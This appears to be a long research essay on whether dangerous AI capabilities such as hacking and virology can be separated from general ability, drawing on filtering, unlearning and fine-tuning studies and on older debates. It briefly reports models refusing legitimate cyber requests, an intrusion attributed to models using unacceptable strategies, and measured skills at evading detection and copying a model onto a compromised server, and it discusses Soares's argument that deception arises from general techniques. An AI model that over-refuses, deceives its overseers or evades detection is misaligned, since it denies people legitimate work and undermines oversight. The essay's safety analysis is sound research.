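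In a direct test, researchers would train three copies of one base model, using the same computing power for each. One copy would train on ordinary programming with every security exercise removed, one on mathematics, and one on exploit development. Researchers would then test all three on hacking, biology and persuasion. If the skills share a core, the mathematics copy should also get better at hacking. If hacking merely overlaps with programming, the programming copy should improve at it and the mathematics copy should hardly change. If the skills are distinct, only the copy trained on exploit development should improve at hacking.

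Until somebody runs such a test on a strong model, Opus 5 is better evidence that programming and hacking are linked than that a single ability underlies all dangerous capabilities. The two fields are closely related. If a model became more persuasive after training only on programming, that would be more surprising and stronger evidence for a single ability.

General progress does not always improve a model's security results. Anthropic also did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cyber tasks, and it was better than Sonnet 4.6 at programming and most professional work. It scored on 54.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, up from 31.6%. But on CyberGym, where a model reads a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it, success fell from 65.2% to 52.7%. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, too many for chance to reasonably explain the fall.

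Refusals might explain why Sonnet 5 scored lower than Sonnet 4.6 on this test. Anthropic had switched off its filters, but the model could still refuse, and in other tests Sonnet 5 was more likely than Sonnet 4.6 to refuse legitimate cyber requests. However, refusals should also have lowered its OSS-Fuzz score, unless the wording of that task seemed less suspicious. Sonnet 4.6 might also have had some relevant training that Sonnet 5 lacked, which would be slight evidence that specific practice matters.

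### How the skill probably transfers

Hacking and programming involve much of the same work. To find out why a browser crashes on a certain web page, a programmer reads the code, works out what was in memory at the moment of the crash, forms a theory, changes something and runs the program again. An attacker who wants to exploit the crash starts the same way. Their work differs only later, when the programmer fixes the bug and the attacker arranges the memory so that the browser runs the attacker's code. Training on thousands of ordinary bugs therefore gives a model practice in most of what an attacker does.

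Planning and recovering from errors are useful even more widely. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as much better than earlier models at checking its own work and trying again until it succeeds. In one task, it had to rebuild a machine part as a three-dimensional computer model from a drawing it had no way to view. Opus 5 wrote a program to extract the shape from the raw pixels. The task was unrelated to security, but finding ways around obstacles is a large part of hacking.

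Opus 4.8 seems to have been weaker in this respect. On a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, it achieved a 33-fold speedup, compared with 51-fold for the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that it usually made one more round of changes, rated the result good enough, and stopped. Its best attempts came close to the older model's best.

A rough check using ExploitBench suggests that Opus 5's progress in hacking came from more than greater persistence. In half of the attempts, the scaffold urged models to continue. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 steps with that encouragement, while Opus 5 averaged 9.62 without it and 10.14 with it. Opus 5 had evidently improved in other ways, perhaps by reading code more accurately or learning more from each failed attempt.

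A simple calculation shows how general training could produce a large gain in exploitation and still leave a gap. Suppose that an exploit requires four steps that also occur in ordinary programming and one that is specific to attacks, such as defeating a memory protection. If the model succeeds at each shared step 60% of the time, and at the special step 60% of the time, its chance of finishing is:

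0.6⁴ × 0.6 ≈ 8%

If general training raises the shared steps to 95% and leaves the special one alone, the chance becomes:

0.95⁴ × 0.6 ≈ 49%

These numbers were chosen to resemble the Firefox results for the two Opus models, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation. They do show that a capability can depend on both distinct skills and a shared core. Most of the improvement comes from the shared parts, but the model can't get above 60% until it also improves at the special step.

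General ability may also determine whether specific training works at all, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model succeeds at an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a training run of 1,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of producing a success. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, the same run will almost certainly produce several. Better programming could raise a model's success rate from the first level to the second without making it a dangerous hacker, and a modest amount of practice might then make it one. So even if Anthropic did train its Mythos models on attacks, that training may have worked as well as it did because the models were already good programmers.

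Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers AISI's tests of OpenAI's model. AISI warned that further increases in hacking skill could follow quickly if that skill is a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and autonomy. Companies have strong commercial reasons to pursue all three.

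## Attempts to remove or add a single dangerous skill

Opus 5 got better at hacking without being deliberately trained for it, but Anthropic changed so much else about the model that the cause is hard to identify. An intervention makes the cause easier to identify by changing one thing on purpose. For example, a developer can train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data covered dangerous biology. Any reliable difference in their scores must come from that data, because company budget, model size and release date are the same for both.

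A skill is separable by removal if an intervention can greatly and lastingly reduce it while leaving other abilities roughly unchanged. If a little further training brings the skill back, the intervention probably only suppressed it.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a model ignorant of a subject by removing relevant texts from its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back.

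The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. The unfiltered model got about half right, compared with 25% for guessing. But always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that doesn't show the model the options side by side, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. Outside biology, the researchers tested 53 academic subjects, common sense and reading, and found no overall loss.

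O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on scientific papers about dangerous biology. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models with earlier safeguards could withstand. A determined group could train for longer, but the researchers think it might struggle to collect enough good data.

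Anthropic's own filter had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a medium-sized model, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in code, prose or general knowledge. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

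(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model knew little about these subjects, so there was not much to remove. Filtering too aggressively mainly weakened the model in ordinary chemistry and biology, which suggests that hazardous and harmless science overlap. The researchers left the question of retraining to later work.

Filtering out individual tokens may work better than filtering out whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports on models trained on data with medical tokens filtered out. The filtered model with 1.8 billion weights learned medicine as slowly as if it had been trained with 7,000 times less computing power.

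### Unlearning after training

Unlearning means changing a finished model so that it loses a particular ability. It is much cheaper than filtering because the developer does not have to retrain the model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous text produces scrambled activity inside the network while ordinary text produces the usual activity. In standard tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

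Methods of this kind usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, and sometimes within a few dozen. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers trained the models on general Wikipedia articles. Those articles presumably taught the models very little about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier description of changes such as circuit breaking as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. The filtered models did not regain any of the knowledge when trained on the same articles.

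An unlearning method can block a model's usual way of retrieving knowledge without deleting it. Unlearning results are therefore poor evidence of separability unless somebody has tried and failed to reverse the unlearning.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, GRAM, that combines features of both approaches. It gives a model an extra group of neurons for each dangerous subject. When the training text is about virology, the whole network helps make the prediction, but training changes only the virology group's weights. After training, the developer can delete the virology group or leave it in place for trusted users.

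Anthropic and its partner AE Studio tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Deleting a group worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, without harming general performance. A small amount of retraining recovered about as little of the deleted knowledge as it did after filtering. The results held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models have.

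The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, so the cybersecurity result doesn't establish that hacking ability can be removed. A model that is bad at predicting security articles might still find a memory error in a program, using what it learned from ordinary code. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and it warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

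### The attempt to limit Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The announcement doesn't describe the method or give scores for a version trained without these efforts, so the closest comparison is with the previous model, Opus 4.6.

Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports the cyber results from Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic's later card for Opus 4.8 gives a more exact CyberGym score for Opus 4.7. The SWE-bench results come from Tabbit, a website that lists Anthropic's official figures. Anthropic's announcement gives the results for CursorBench, a programming test. The virology scores are from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026).

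| Test | Subject | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 96% | 96% |
| CyberGym | Triggering known flaws | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| Firefox, partial exploits | Exploit development | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| Firefox, working exploits | Exploit development | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Programming | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| CursorBench | Programming | 58% | 70% |
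| Virology troubleshooting | Biology | 48.3% | 50.0% |

On all three programming tests, the odds of success rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 1.7. If a single ability drove every score, as in the Rasch formula, the odds on CyberGym should have risen by about the same factor. They were 2.8 for Opus 4.6 (73.8/26.2), so the predicted score for Opus 4.7 is:

(2.8 × 1.65) / (1 + 2.8 × 1.65) ≈ 82%

The model scored 9 points lower than that. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so chance would rarely move the difference between two models by more than about 3 points. Hacking stayed level on this test while programming improved, as one would expect if Anthropic's effort had worked.

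The Firefox results do not show the same thing. The same factor predicts partial exploits in about a third of attempts, and Opus 4.7 did at least that well. The Opus 4.8 card lists a lower figure, 35.2%, without explaining the change. Working exploits were too rare to compare, at about 2 in 250 attempts for the older model and 3 for the newer one. Cybench doesn't allow a useful comparison either, because both models scored near the maximum.

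Even the CyberGym result may have another cause. The virology score also barely rose, though nothing in the announcement suggests a similar effort there. Sonnet 5 did worse than its predecessor on CyberGym while improving at programming, so CyberGym scores do not always rise with coding ability. Scores also depend on the effort put into testing. Anthropic originally reported 66.6% for Opus 4.6, then raised this to 73.8% after adjusting its scaffold to get more out of the model. Against the old figure, Opus 4.7 would have appeared to gain 6.5 points.

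At most, Anthropic stopped one part of Opus 4.7's hacking ability from growing. The model could still trigger nearly three-quarters of the flaws, so that ability was far from removed. The next model, Opus 4.8, reached 78.8% on CyberGym and produced working Firefox exploits in 8.8% of attempts. Anthropic may have dropped the effort by then, or general progress may have outweighed its effect.

### Training a model for one danger

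OpenAI ran the opposite experiment before it released gpt-oss, an open model, in August 2025. Anyone can download and retrain an open model, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They used reinforcement learning to produce one version that specialised in biology and another in hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

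The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On long questions about creating biological threats, it beat the experts' score of about 20%, while the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had given it extra training on that task.

After training on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, the hacking version did only slightly better on professional-level ones, and the gain could have been due to chance. Neither it nor the original model completed any of five cyber ranges without hints. The researchers also tried other methods, such as having the model imitate a stronger model's successful solutions, and none added more than four percentage points.

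Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to ending the model's refusals and letting it browse the web. Neither change could do much for hacking, because the original model never refused the cyber tests and the hacking version didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The biology gain therefore may not mean that biological skill is easier to add than hacking skill, since much of the apparent new skill was knowledge the model had been withholding or could now look up. The persuasion trials had a similar result, because the reward model helped mainly by choosing among replies that the small model could already write.

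The hacking version's mistakes support the idea of a shared core. Most were failures of general skill, such as misjudging how long a command could run, struggling with tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on agentic work, so practice at hacking puzzles did little to fix these weaknesses.

This is only moderate evidence, however. There were only 264 puzzles, and none involved previously unknown flaws in real software, so a larger and more realistic set might have taught the model more. Gpt-oss is also weak by current standards, and the same training might do much more for a model that already solved a few of the harder tasks. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that neither version reached OpenAI's High threshold.

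### Specialised knowledge and general skill

These experiments suggest that removing specialised knowledge from a model does less damage to its other abilities than removing a skill built from general reasoning and coding. A fact about one virus may appear in only a few documents, and little else depends on it. Hacking relies largely on abilities that a model also learns from ordinary programming, so filtering out every text that teaches them would leave a model that could not program.

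O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful material from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving.

The clearest contrary case is gpt-oss, where removing specialised texts did not remove the knowledge. OpenAI had cut several of the model's biology datasets roughly in half, yet it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had no such cut.

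Repetition may explain this. Suppose each document containing a fact gives a model a 5% chance of learning it. With n such documents, the chance of learning it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Documents containing the fact | Chance of learning it |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 0 | 0% |

Removing half the documents hardly matters compared with removing 95% of them, which has a large effect. A filter that misses many documents could therefore have little effect, which might help to explain why Anthropic's filter had only a modest one. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that hid the effect of removing documents.

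GRAM's obscure programming language is a different kind of exception, because using a language is a skill and deleting the relevant neurons still removed it, at least as measured by text prediction. The most important factor may be whether the texts that teach an ability are few and easy to identify. A model can't write much in an obscure language without having seen it, but it can learn most of hacking from ordinary code.

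If that is right, developers may be able to remove some abilities in each dangerous field but not others. In cybersecurity, some techniques for defeating a particular memory protection may appear in so few documents that a filter could catch them. In biology, filtering might remove facts about dangerous viruses but leave the ability to plan an experiment or work out why one failed. *Deep Ignorance* tested small models with no training as agents on factual questions, so it provides little evidence about whether filtering removes abilities like these.

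### Looking up what is missing

A model may not need to remember a fact if it can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, because they could still read and use a technical passage even though they lacked the knowledge themselves. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so the two methods protect against different things. However, when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

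Real searches are harder because the model has to find the right page itself. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if dangerous information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model's help. This point is less reassuring when the model is an agent that acts on its own or can combine many sources faster than a person could. Some practical laboratory knowledge may not be written down anywhere, so no search would find it.

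The experiments on gpt-oss suggest that knowledge is also the easier of the two to restore. Browsing contributed substantially to the biology results but almost nothing to the hacking results. A developer who relies on filtering therefore has to control what the model can read after training as well as during it. For models that stay on the developer's own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive material in a separate database that the model can consult only when working for trusted users.

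## Whether separate skills would stay separate in stronger models

Filtering the training data can keep a small model from learning dangerous biology, but a much stronger model might work out or look up what the filter removed. The fourth premise of the argument for separability is that skills distinct now will stay distinct as models improve. If that is false, a low score on one dangerous capability may mean only that the capability will appear later. People were debating this before language models could hack, so we can compare some of their expectations with what happened.

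### Red cars and blue cars

The AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a long written debate in September 2021. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks making advanced AI safe is extremely difficult. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he thought AI might become very good at science without becoming good at pursuing goals in the world.

Yudkowsky compared keeping an AI's skills separate to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Driving is the same whatever the paint, so a system that practises only on red cars will also be able to drive blue ones. A developer might get it to refuse blue cars, but could not make it very good at driving red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones. The argument has three premises.

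1. Many tasks that look unrelated require the same deep patterns of problem-solving, such as searching for actions that will lead to a chosen result.
2. Training a system until it is very good at one of these tasks tends to produce those patterns.
3. A system that has the patterns can use them on other tasks with little change, including tasks it never practised.

Yudkowsky applied this to the AI that current methods are likely to produce first, not to every possible AI. He pointed out that people can design cars although the brain has no "Car Design Cortex". He also cited GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, which had a simpler design and generalized to more tasks than he expected.

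The human example is weaker than it looks. Evolution never selected people for designing cars, so anyone who can do it must be reusing older abilities. That doesn't show the reuse is easy, and car designers also need years of specific training.

The best reply to the whole argument is that a car's color makes no difference to driving it, whereas dangerous capabilities require different facts, tools and feedback. The first premise therefore needs checking for each pair of skills. Programming and hacking may be nearly as similar as driving a red car and driving a blue one, since Opus 5 improved at hacking without deliberate training in it. Hacking and virology seem less similar, because GPT-6 Astra improved greatly at hacking but hardly at all on many tests of virology.

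Yudkowsky also thought that people who do not know what two tasks have in common will overestimate how separate the tasks are. Ngo replied that people who do not know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any mind able to see could also hear.

Ngo's example of a separate skill was long-term memory. An agent trained on tasks that last hours or days might reason well over that period but still forget what it was doing after a month. Yudkowsky answered that Transformer-XL, an early language model, was trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens but could handle about 4,000. Ngo did not find this tenfold increase surprising.

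Later results partly support each of them. METR's time horizons have risen sharply, so models can stay on course for much longer than before. But developers also train models on long tasks, so this is not clear evidence that the skill came from general ability alone. GPT-5 still scored zero for storing new memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Harmful skills from harmless parts

Nate Soares, who moderated that debate, made a related argument in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), responding to researchers who hoped to train AI systems not to deceive people. Soares thinks deception is not a separate capability that training can remove. If deceiving its operators would help an AI achieve its objective, that is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at finding and using helpful facts may find this one too.

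He argues that a capable AI needs general techniques, such as simplifying a problem, looking at it from another angle, or translating it into an abstract form and carrying the solution back. None of these is deceptive in itself, he says, and training them away would cripple the AI. But they can combine into a deceptive plan in a way that never came up in training. A developer can therefore penalise every kind of deception seen so far and still leave the AI able to deceive in a new way. Early success is weak evidence that the training worked, because an AI that has not yet mastered the techniques has fewer ways to deceive.

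The same reasoning applies to any dangerous skill that consists mostly of general steps. Much of hacking is like this because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. The intrusion at Hugging Face is also consistent with this reasoning, because OpenAI attributed it to models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks.

However, a model will not easily work out a fact about a particular virus by rearranging general techniques if it has never seen that fact and cannot look it up. The argument also doesn't establish when a model would combine its techniques in a dangerous way, since a way to do so can exist for years before any model finds it. Soares accepts that a developer could solve the problem by building an AI whose goals would not be served by deception, or by understanding an AI's thinking well enough to stop the techniques combining in that way. He thinks the second option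 requires far more understanding than its supporters expect.

### Specialists and services

Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about AI in 2008. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected that developers would have to train AI in many specific domains, with little carrying over between them. If so, each dangerous skill would need its own training, and a developer could leave one out. This summary comes from Hanson's opponent, so it may not represent his view fairly.

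GPT-3 counts against Hanson's view, because one model learned many tasks from one kind of training. A defender of Hanson could reply that the model's training text covered an enormous number of domains, so in a sense it had practised them all. Epoch AI quotes the writer Steve Newman asking how far developers can get by "simply putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning in the training data. Yudkowsky himself thought GPT-3 relied heavily on memorised, shallow patterns. In a later exchange with Ngo, he granted that its abilities were some evidence for a rival view.

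In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a fuller case for specialisation. He proposed that general AI would consist of many services that use one another. He listed theorem proving, computer hacking, computer security and military strategy among the services that developers would build, or easily could build, as largely distinct systems.

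Drexler argued that many bodies of knowledge depend little on one another. A person can learn organic chemistry, for example, without learning financial management. He thought this made it more efficient to learn and use them separately, as companies do when they employ specialists, and he expected AI developers to divide the work for similar reasons. He cited a translation system that passed pieces of each sentence to a few of its thousands of small networks. These networks all started with the same design and specialised during training.

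In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems, but that a single technology now translated text, answered medical questions and wrote code. He thought language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his earlier argument that one general agent would be more complex than a set of services. He still saw specialisation in practice, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts. But these methods also make it easy to specialise a general model, including for dangerous uses.

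Even Drexler's original account gives little support to the fourth premise. One of the services he describes is developing new services, so when no existing system can do a task, another system can build one that does on demand. Capabilities could therefore be spread across separate systems without any of them being missing for long.

Ngo wrote in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021) that AI systems had mastered chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and the prediction of protein structures with much less generality than people expected. He expected this trend to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research. Yudkowsky commented that he could accept an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before any catastrophe, but not one designing molecular machines. Since both men allowed for AI doing very advanced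 mathematics first, we can't tell from success in that field which of them was right.

The trend also gives less reason than it did in 2021 to expect skills to stay separate. A chess program could only play chess, but the models that now write software can also break into networks.

### Arguments from jaggedness itself

Toner predicts that AI will keep improving but remain bad at some important things. In late 2024, leading models got about half of a set of PhD-level science questions right but struggled to determine whether two lines on a page crossed once or twice. She argues that progress depends on conditions that differ between tasks, such as whether anyone can check the result, and that these differences will not disappear soon.

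One such condition is contact with the physical world. Robots can already mix some kinds of material and measure their properties, so an AI could run many such experiments. Other research depends on tinkering. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds a part, finds that it does not quite work, and builds another. An AI without decades of hands-on experience might give poor advice even if someone showed it the equipment by video.

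Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but she wants more attention to the order in which capabilities arrive and the time between them. Her argument therefore supports only a modest version of the fourth premise, in which gaps last long enough to matter but not forever.

She also describes the main objection, which is that once AI can do AI research, it will be able to fix whatever AI is bad at. The objection is strong where AI needs a better training method, but weaker where it needs experience, because even a very good researcher has to wait for a slow experiment to finish.

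Ethan Mollick, who helped introduce the phrase "jagged technological frontier", makes a similar prediction in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* (December 2025). He gives memory as an example of a weakness that may be harder to fix than researchers expect, since language models do not permanently learn from new tasks. He adds that even a small weakness can stop AI from doing a whole job. In one study, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 medical reviews in two days, which would have taken people about 12 years of work. But it could not email the original researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to be involved, even though this limitation caused less than 1% of the errors.

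Tomas Pueyo, whose view Mollick discusses, thinks relative weaknesses will stop mattering. He argues that human ability is more or less fixed, so if AI keeps improving at everything, even its weakest skills will eventually exceed human ability. Mollick answers that some weaknesses, such as memory, may hardly improve. Pueyo's point matters for dangerous capabilities because a model could always be worse at biology than at hacking and still become good enough at both to cause severe harm.

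Mollick does not think every AI skill needs separate training. Willison quotes a passage from April 2025 in which Mollick wrote that AI could already do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it had no specific training for. In a 2026 interview, Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick*, he still stressed jaggedness, which is compatible with rapid general progress, and was surprised at how little AI's progress had slowed.

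### How general ability makes up for missing training

A small extension of the Rasch formula shows how this can happen. Let g be a model's general ability, t the benefit of practising a particular skill, and b the difficulty of a task. The probability of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + t − b))

Suppose a developer trains a model on one skill (t = 2) but not on another (t = 0). Tests of both skills have a difficulty of 3.

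| General ability | Practised skill | Unpractised skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| 5 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 7 | 99.8% | 98% | 2 points |

The gap almost disappears, even though nobody has trained the second skill and practice still counts for as much as before. It would reappear on harder tests. With a general ability of 5 and a difficulty of 7, the scores would again be 50% and 12%. A gap can therefore close on today's benchmarks and still matter against better-defended targets.

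In this model, the unpractised skill reaches any given score once general ability has risen by another 2 units. If general ability rises by 2 units a year, leaving a skill out of training delays it by a year. If general ability rises twice as fast, the delay falls to six months.

The formula assumes that general ability can fully replace practice, which will not always be true. If one step of a task requires a fact the model does not know, better reasoning may not raise the task's success rate above the rate for that step. Such a gap could last through many generations of models.

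### What else closes gaps or keeps them open

Agents can sometimes get the knowledge or tools they lack. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models technical abstracts, the models could still use them. Agents with web access can search for such texts, and agents that write software can build missing tools. Agents have more trouble getting knowledge that nobody has written down.

Developers also work on the weaknesses that customers notice. Mollick uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Once developers fix such a problem, many uses become possible at once. Mollick says mathematics improved rapidly after it became an obvious barrier. He expects more sudden advances of this kind, with little warning.

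Customers want some dangerous skills more than others. Security companies will pay for a model that can develop exploits, because it helps them test their defences. Far fewer legitimate customers need a model that can avoid detection, so developers have less reason to work on evasion. This may be one cause of the flat evasion scores in Irregular's tests.

A gap between two skills can persist when one of them depends on scarce or secret data, or when feedback on it is slow. A model can try thousands of attacks on software in a day and see at once which ones work, but a biological experiment may take days and need a laboratory. Reinforcement learning will therefore probably improve hacking faster than laboratory skill, even if both draw on the same reasoning.

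Developers can also choose not to work on a skill, as Anthropic may have done for a time with advanced mathematics. But this affects only their own models, and general progress may improve the skill anyway. Anthropic tried to hold back Opus 4.7's hacking skills, but Opus 4.8 was better at hacking than either of its two predecessors.

### How long gaps have lasted

The table lists five dated cases in which models could do one thing well but a related or seemingly easier thing badly. Where a case compares models, the dates are their release dates.

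| Source | Strong ability | Weak ability | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Single expert-level hacking tasks | Finishing a whole simulated attack | After April 2025 to April 2026 | Up to 12 months |
| Air and colleagues | Breaking into a server | Setting up a working copy of a model there | May 2025 (Opus 4) to February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | About 9 months |
| Mollick | Summarising a topic for slides | Producing attractive slides | Late 2024 or earlier to November 2025 | About a year or more |
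| Irregular | Network attacks and exploits | Avoiding detection | December 2025 (GPT-5.2-Codex) to September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), still open | At least 9 months |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Mollick | General knowledge | Storing new memories | March 2023 (GPT-4) to December 2025, still open | At least 33 months |

The three gaps that closed lasted about 11 months on average. That figure is too low as a general estimate, because it leaves out the gaps that were still open. If gaps close at a constant rate, a better estimate is the total time during which people observed them, divided by the number that closed:

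(12 + 9 + 12 + 9 + 33) / 3 = 25 months

This figure is rough because the five cases were hand-picked and memory accounts for almost half of the total time. The rate probably also varies between skills. The two dangerous gaps that closed both involved joining steps or handling software, skills that are useful in ordinary work and that developers had strong reasons to improve.

A gap of one or two years may still give defenders time to fix software or governments time to improve the screening of DNA orders. But it is short compared with the time it takes to pass laws or build institutions, so a policy that relies on models continuing to lack one dangerous skill may soon be out of date.

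### Why a closed gap fits both views

Suppose a new model suddenly becomes good at evading detection. Its general ability may have risen enough to make up for a lack of practice, or its developer may have started training it on evasion. In the formula above, raising g by 2 has the same effect on the evasion score as raising t by 2. The difficulty with the "deep" and "contingent" worlds therefore also applies to changes over time.

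GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. According to second-hand notes on remarks by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, this was largely because someone at the company had added a great deal of chess to the training data. Anyone who saw only the scores could have mistaken the effect of that training for general progress in abilities shared across skills.

A developer may also make the reverse mistake. After training a model on a weak skill, they may credit that training for a higher score when general progress would have raised the score anyway.

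The timing of improvements can help distinguish the explanations. If general ability closes gaps, several weak skills should improve together, including some that nobody worked on, but if separate training closes them, each skill should improve when a developer begins to work on it. Testing this requires developers to disclose what they trained and when. Evasion would be a good skill to watch because its scores have been flat for several models. If they rose in a model whose developer had verifiably left evasion out of training, that would be strong evidence that the skill doesn't need its own training.
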